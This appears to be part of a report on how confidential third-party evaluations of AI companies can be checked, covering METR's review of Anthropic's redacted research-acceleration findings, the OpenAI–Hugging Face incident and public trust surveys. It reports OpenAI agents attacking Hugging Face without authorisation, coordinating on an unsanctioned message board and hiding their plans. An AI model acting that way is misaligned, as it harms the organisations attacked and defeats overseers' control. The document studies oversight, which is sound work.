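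Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in the post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He said that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would disclose commercially sensitive information and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

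The roadmap argument is serious, especially for anyone who fears rapid progress. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. An outsider can't tell whether safety or business was the reason for a particular redaction. Both of McCandlish's reasons support keeping the evidence from competitors and the general public, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping it from another evaluator or a public official who builds no AI models and can keep a secret.

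### The private version of Anthropic's August report

METR's access did allow one check that ordinary readers could not have done, because METR saw a private version of the report Anthropic published in August on the risks from its models. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one important indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

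Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public statement was true of that indicator, but Anthropic had left out how close the number was and how unsure it was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because a doubling is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quoted METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

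Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish this criticism, including the figure of 1.97, which Anthropic could presumably have redacted. It had also given METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a sabotage report in 2025, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator that reads both versions can tell the public when the redacted one is misleading, even if it can't publish the unredacted one.

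### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

Outsiders can sometimes compare an evaluator's report with the company's own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI wrote one account and outside investigators wrote another, and both came out in late August. The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for Redwood Research. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* compares the two reports:

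| | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided the scope | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Time at the company | Six days in July and August | No such limit |
| Period covered | The one week in which the agents attacked Hugging Face | The whole two months of the episode |
| Length | 91 pages | 38 pages |

OpenAI invited the investigators and set their terms, but METR lists this investigation among its risk assessments, for which it takes no compensation. The investigators could not question the model or view the infrastructure data directly. They analyzed the records using AI models similar to those in the incident, and Wijk said this analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and called it "very credulous". Running the same records through another company's model would have been a fairly cheap way to find some of these errors.

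The accounts agree on the main point, that a group of agents acted together without authorisation. OpenAI called it the first known case of its kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unsanctioned shared message board. The reports differ mostly in depth and focus. OpenAI's covers a much longer period in less detail and includes a plan for improving the company's security. METR's has much more about how the agents planned together and tried to keep their plans secret.

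thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's report disappointing because it reflected so little on the company's decisions and safety culture. He found the outside report far more alarming. He had expected this kind of behaviour from AI, so his reaction is not a neutral measure of either report, but the contrast he noticed is a reason to have both.

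The two reports agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both relied on OpenAI's records. Anything missing from the company's logs would probably be missing from both reports too. For most of the two months, readers have only OpenAI's version. Hugging Face presumably has its own records of the attack, and an examiner who compared them with OpenAI's could find errors that neither report would reveal.

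According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigations of the worst ones. It also wants the investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, Cotra, Wijk and Greenblatt could have tested their explanations on the model instead of inferring everything from the records.

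### Ways to check work that stays confidential

Several kinds of check could make confidential work easier to trust, and they catch different problems:

| Check | What it could expose | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second evaluator with the same access | One evaluator's leniency, convictions or mistakes | Evidence that the company hides from both |
| Review by colleagues outside the team | One tester's loyalty to the staff they worked with, or hope of a job | A leaning that the whole organisation shares |
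| Disclosure of important redactions | A company's removal of the evidence behind a finding | What that evidence says |
| Preserved evidence | Invented, altered or omitted results, perhaps years later | Anything that nobody recorded |
| A government reader | Softened findings and unjustified redactions | Problems that the government would also rather ignore |
| Testing claims one by one | Reassuring claims that the evidence doesn't support | Risks about which the company has claimed nothing |

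The most direct check on METR's November report would be for a second evaluator to analyse the same data. It should do this before learning METR's answer, which may otherwise pull its own estimate closer to METR's. The two teams could easily disagree without either being biased, because METR's own alternative estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If the second team got 1.4, the choices that caused the difference would matter more to readers than the difference itself.

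Companies have invited several evaluators, but mostly to examine different things, so a company can truthfully announce that it has five evaluators when only one has examined any given question. METR and Redwood Research wrote their report on Hugging Face together, so it counts as one account. Apollo Research and Transluce have separate assignments at OpenAI. Reuters reported that SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but that review can't be used to check METR's conclusion about the speed of research.

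Repeating an eleven-week project in full would be expensive, and every additional person who knows Anthropic's methods could leak them. Anthropic could instead let a second team read METR's 100-page report and spend a few days questioning both METR and Anthropic. This team could tell readers whether the redacted pages support the published conclusions, but it would not discover whether METR had asked for the wrong data. It should have different funders from METR and preferably include someone who expected METR to be wrong.

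METR has already used colleagues as reviewers. According to Bot Mutiny, the team member who had been in job talks with Anthropic declined an offer, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. The review was sensible, but a reviewer who reads only the finished analysis might not notice that the conflicted person had dropped a difficult question partway through.

Colleagues who have not seen the redacted evidence can still test whether the public report makes sense. Cotra (2026) did something similar in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted report. From the public report and Anthropic's policy, she concluded that the company had probably crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, whereas Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.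 Her post shows that outsiders can use the published numbers to question the company's position, but it does not confirm those numbers, and as a METR employee she is likely to trust them.

METR has tried disclosure of redactions more fully than any other check. It had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. This right prevents a company from removing unfavorable material and then presenting the report as complete. In October, METR had also proposed that companies allow private staff interviews and the timely publication of assessments.

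This check could be more informative with little extra effort. Suppose Hana studies an AI company and concludes that its progress has doubled, but she would have estimated a factor of 1.5 using only the evidence she can publish. She could report both numbers. Readers who distrust her could use 1.5, and everyone could see how much her conclusion depended on confidential evidence. The second number reveals no more about the company's secrets than her conclusion already does, though the company might object that it does.

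Disclosing redactions also takes some courage, because the company may not like it. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. A contract requiring the evaluator to publish a standard statement about every important redaction would help, because disclosure would no longer be the evaluator's choice.

Preserving evidence lets others check it later, when trade secrets have lost their value. A training method that Anthropic has to protect in 2026 may be common knowledge by 2029. If Anthropic and METR keep the data, the code and the full report, a later examiner can see whether METR described them fairly. American financial auditors have to keep the records of an audit for seven years, partly so that inspectors can review them. Evaluators would be more careful if they expected someone to review their records, much as the auditors in Gujarat were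 when engineers might repeat their measurements.

METR could also publish a cryptographic hash of its full report, a short string of characters calculated from the text. The hash would reveal nothing useful about a 100-page report, but anyone who later obtained the report could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the text. METR (2026) took a simpler approach with an earlier review, publishing both the original and an updated version and explaining the differences in an appendix. For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, companies would need to preserve the logs and the model itself, so that a later investigator could run it.

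Government officials have the most power to check findings if a law lets them demand the evidence. thezvi suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require the company to hand over the full report. Officials could then see whether METR had softened a finding and whether Anthropic had redacted more than its reasons justified. They would also need experts, who may come from the same small field as the people they are checking.

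Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Officials can make only limited use of a power to demand documents if they don't know that the documents exist.

Apollo Research has proposed testing a company's stated safety claims one by one. Anthropic's statement about its research speed would suit this approach. An evaluator could separately examine whether progress had doubled, whether AI had caused the increase, and whether more computing could explain it, then publish a verdict of "supported", "not supported" or "could not test" for each. A verdict reveals few secrets, so it is more likely than the evidence to survive redaction. Giving a verdict on each claim also makes it harder to write a vague, generally reassuring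 report.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already come close to this. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR answered in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. An evaluator who separates whether a claim is true from whether it is well supported gives readers more than a general impression of safety. The weakness is that the company writes the claims, so if it claims nothing about how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities, nobody tests that. Anthropic dropped a planned check of this division midway through METR's assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

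### Assurance levels

Readers also need a short way to tell a six-day visit from a long investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that serve this purpose. At level 1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies considerably on what the company says. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and level 4 involves continuous verification.

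The investigation at OpenAI probably reaches the first level at most, because OpenAI limited it to one week of events and the investigators could not view the infrastructure data directly. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to the second level. METR used many kinds of internal evidence over eleven weeks, but Anthropic's staff collected much of the data, so METR could not have ruled out a determined attempt to mislead it.

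A level describes how much a conclusion has been checked, and even a carefully checked conclusion can be about the wrong risk. Evaluators would also be tempted to award themselves a high level, and companies would be glad to advertise it, so somebody else should assign the level after reading the unredacted report. The label should state how many evaluators examined the same evidence, because even after a long investigation by METR, readers still have to rely on METR alone.

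## How public distrust of AI companies changes the value of an evaluator's report

When readers have to take METR's word for something, their existing opinions of METR and the company it examined can affect whether they believe it. Surveys show that most Americans distrust AI companies and like the idea of independent testing, but provide much less evidence about whether people would believe a particular evaluator.

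### Surveys of trust in companies, government and independent testers

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 3 per cent had a lot. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that, in a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

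Both polls came after the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's call for a slowdown, which may have increased distrust, but distrust was already common. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over through YouGov's online panel in November and December 2025. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

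Two more surveys compared companies with other possible judges. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey on who should test AI systems before release. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. In a question about a dispute over a model, it asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe.

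| What the survey asked | AI companies | Government | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? (Anthropic) | 15% | 20% (federal) | 43% |
| Who should test AI before its release? (Vigers and Lall) | 37% | 48% | 72% |
| Whom do you trust more to judge whether the model is safe? (Verasight) | 14% (Anthropic) | 30% | Not an option |

Anthropic has called for mandatory independent testing, so it benefits from a high score for independent experts. But Gallup found the same ranking, and Anthropic had no reason to invent such a poor result for itself.

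Support for outside testing is broad but may not be deep. In Verasight's survey, 89 per cent wanted a third party to review the most powerful systems before release. The reported answers to that question include no "not sure". On another question, about whether to trust the government or Anthropic, 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation, which was one of the answers offered. Many of the 89 per cent had probably never thought about third-party review. In Anthropic's survey, 29 per cent chose independent watchdogs with real power as one of the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, while 47 per cent chose making companies legally liable for harm.

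All of these questions also presuppose that the testers are independent, and none mentions former employees, free model use or a joint business. Someone who wants "independent experts" to test AI might be glad to have METR do it, or might think METR doesn't qualify.

A government evaluator would not have the companies' ties, but it would still face public distrust. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 May, in which two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure appropriate use. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that less than half of adults trust information from government agencies. In another AP-NORC poll, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about 8 in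 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, yet 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found distrust of AI brands almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Overall, people preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but only by about 3 percentage points. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. An AI company's own assurances may therefore count for more in Brazil than in the UK.

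### Experiments on seals and labels

No published experiment seems to test whether an outside evaluation of a frontier model makes people trust the model or its developer. The closest experiments test seals and certification labels on AI products, and their results conflict.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This is consistent with the concern that evaluators' ties can reduce trust in their reports, although people who trust institutions may also find it easier to trust AI.

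In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance with an automated adviser. Each person's adviser had either no outside check, certification from a reliable agency, or a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences. The type of check had almost no effect on trust. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed had a much larger effect. If people react to AI companies in the same way, the next incident could affect public trust more than any evaluation.

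However, three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple label raised trust in an AI system and the intention to use it, and that a label listing the principles behind it worked better. The first experiment used 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, most of them living in Germany, so its result may not hold for the wider public. People who saw a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less, which could give companies a commercial reason to seek certification.

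*Frontier AI Auditing* cites research from several industries showing that audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting did. An AI evaluator can't assume that its reports will have the same effect, because readers of a financial audit know that auditors face inspections and penalties.

These experiments also tested only favorable findings, because a seal on a product means that the product passed. They give no evidence on how people would respond to a warning.

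### Why distrust raises the stakes

When people don't trust AI companies, they have to rely almost entirely on an outside evaluator's report to judge whether a model is safe, instead of using it as a second opinion. Any tie between the evaluator and the company that weakens the report therefore matters more. As Tom's Guide noted, a company that can restrict an investigation or keep its findings private is still asking the public to take its word.

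Suppose Iris thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model is unsafe. An honest evaluator would report that the model is safe in 90 per cent of cases where it is safe, and would mistakenly do so in 20 per cent of cases where it is unsafe. A captured evaluator, whose conflicts of interest decide its findings, would report that the model is safe every time.

If Iris is sure that the evaluator is honest, a reassuring report lowers her estimate to about 9 per cent. If she thinks capture is as likely as a coin toss, she should expect a reassuring report in 60 per cent of unsafe cases (halfway between 20 and 100) and 95 per cent of safe ones. Her new estimate is

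(0.3 × 0.60) / (0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21, or about 21 per cent.

If she thinks capture is 90 per cent likely, the estimate only drops to about 28 per cent, so the evaluator's report is of almost no use to her.

How much her doubts about the evaluator matter depends on how much she trusts the company. Suppose she trusts the company's tests as much as an honest evaluator's, and the two make their mistakes independently. The company's reassurance lowers her estimate to 9 per cent before the evaluator reports. The evaluator's reassurance then lowers it to about 2 per cent if she has ruled out capture, or about 6 per cent if she thinks capture is as likely as not, a difference of only 4 points. If she gives the company's reassurance no weight, her estimate after the evaluator's report is 9 per cent in the first case and 21 per cent in the second, a difference of 12 points.

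A warning, by contrast, raises Iris's estimate to about 77 per cent no matter how likely she thinks capture is, because a captured evaluator would never have issued one. But a real evaluator that wanted to look independent could publish a few minor criticisms and hold back the serious one, so a warning deserves this much weight only if it really hurts the company.

### Readers who suspect a leaning towards alarm

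Now suppose Iris isn't worried that the evaluator favours the company. She suspects that its staff are so convinced of the danger that they would issue a warning about any model. Reassurance from such an evaluator would be convincing, while a warning would tell her little:

| How likely Iris thinks the bias is | Favour to the company: after reassurance | Favour to the company: after a warning | Alarm: after reassurance | Alarm: after a warning |
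|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 9% | 77% | 9% | 77% |
| 50% | 21% | 77% | 9% | 41% |
| 90% | 28% | 77% | 9% | 32% |

The percentages are her new estimates of the chance that the model is unsafe. If she is 90 per cent sure that the evaluator is an alarmist, its warning barely raises her estimate from the original 30 per cent.

An evaluator has the most difficulty persuading readers who suspect it could be biased in either direction. Suppose Iris thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the evaluator always reassures, a 45 per cent chance that it always warns, and a 10 per cent chance that it is honest. A reassuring report lowers her estimate of the risk to about 27 per cent and a warning raises it to about 33 per cent, so the evaluator could do months of excellent work and leave her estimate almost unchanged.

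An evaluator is better placed if some people suspect it of favouring the company and others suspect it of alarmism, because its warnings would persuade the first group and its reassurances would persuade the second. METR, which critics have accused of both, might be able to persuade each group in turn. But people can also choose their suspicion after they see the result. Someone who wants the model on sale can plausibly dismiss a warning as alarmism, and someone who wants it banned can plausibly dismiss reassurance as bias towards the company.

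An evaluator with a well-known leaning may therefore be more useful than one that people vaguely suspect of all kinds of bias. If a group that has campaigned against AI companies for years examines a model and calls it safe, that finding should persuade almost anyone, whereas its warnings would persuade very few people who weren't already worried.

In this example, a reassuring report can never make Iris more worried, but it might have that effect on real readers. *Why So Skeptical?* describes an online experiment in which 757 people judged web seals, badges that websites display to show they are secure or trustworthy. Scepticism about a seal made people suspect manipulation and mistrust the website's provider more. A reader who thinks an AI company has hired an evaluator that will go easy on it might likewise become more suspicious of the company for not hiring a better one.

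### The argument for accepting an evaluator with ties

People who defend evaluators with ties can accept this arithmetic and still object to the strict view. If nobody without ties can do the work, refusing evaluators who have them leaves the public with only the company's claims. The people who distrust the company most would lose the most, because they trust its claims the least.

The example gives this argument some support. An evaluator with a 50 per cent chance of being captured would still, on average, issue warnings about 40 of every 100 unsafe models, whereas without an evaluator there would be none. Its reassurance is also somewhat informative, lowering Iris's estimate from 30 per cent to 21 per cent.

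Avoiding ties also doesn't help much if the company gives the evaluator too little time to do a proper job. NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed having four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before release, although AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Suppose a rushed but honest evaluator overlooks the danger in half of all unsafe models, rather than a fifth. Its reassurance would bring Iris's estimate to about 19 per cent, hardly better than she would get from a well-prepared evaluator that might be captured.

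Supporters of the strict view can reasonably reply that the benefit depends on readers knowing about the ties. Someone who wrongly rules out capture will lower their estimate to 9 per cent when the evidence supports lowering it only to 21. Across a large public, that false confidence could do more harm than a few extra warnings do good, especially if the company quotes the evaluation in its advertising. A company the public distrusts has the most to gain from an evaluator's good reputation.

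Sometimes an evaluator without ties to the AI companies could do the work instead. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society could evaluate models. They would need access, though. As long as the companies decide who gets it, they are partly responsible for the shortage of untied evaluators, so that shortage is a weak excuse for relying on evaluators with ties.

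### Who reads the published methods

Replicable methods could reduce Iris's suspicion, but she would probably never read them. De Almeida and colleagues note that auditors write mostly for regulators and experts, which makes their reports ineffective for ordinary users. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, worried that technical measurements might overwhelm or bore users. Many liked the idea of a central, independent body issuing the labels.

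People may value a check they can't follow. In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants understood verification seals the least but wanted verification the most. It may be enough for them to know that a competent person they trust has checked the work.

Most of the benefit would therefore reach the public through others. METR could publish its code, a rival expert could run it and get the same result, and a journalist could report that the two agree. Iris would not have read any of the code, but she may now put the chance that METR is captured at 10 per cent instead of 50. METR's reassurance would then bring her estimate to about 12 per cent rather than 21.

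Having others vouch for METR only works if the reader believes them, and journalists are not an obvious choice. In a June survey by Gallup (2026), 17 per cent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in newspapers, 14 per cent in television news and 20 per cent in large technology companies. People may trust the newspaper they read more than newspapers in general, so these figures probably understate how many people a good reporter could convince. Confidence in higher education was 38 per cent, which suggests that a university team that reran METR's tests might convince more people than a news story about METR.

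Journalists and academics also need to know which evaluators deserve their support. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed to the lack of clear frameworks for deciding which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites interviews with AI auditors which suggest that the variety of auditing methods can reduce users' trust. If two evaluators test the same model in different ways and get different results, an expert may learn something from the difference, but a newspaper reader is more likely to conclude that nobody knows the answer.
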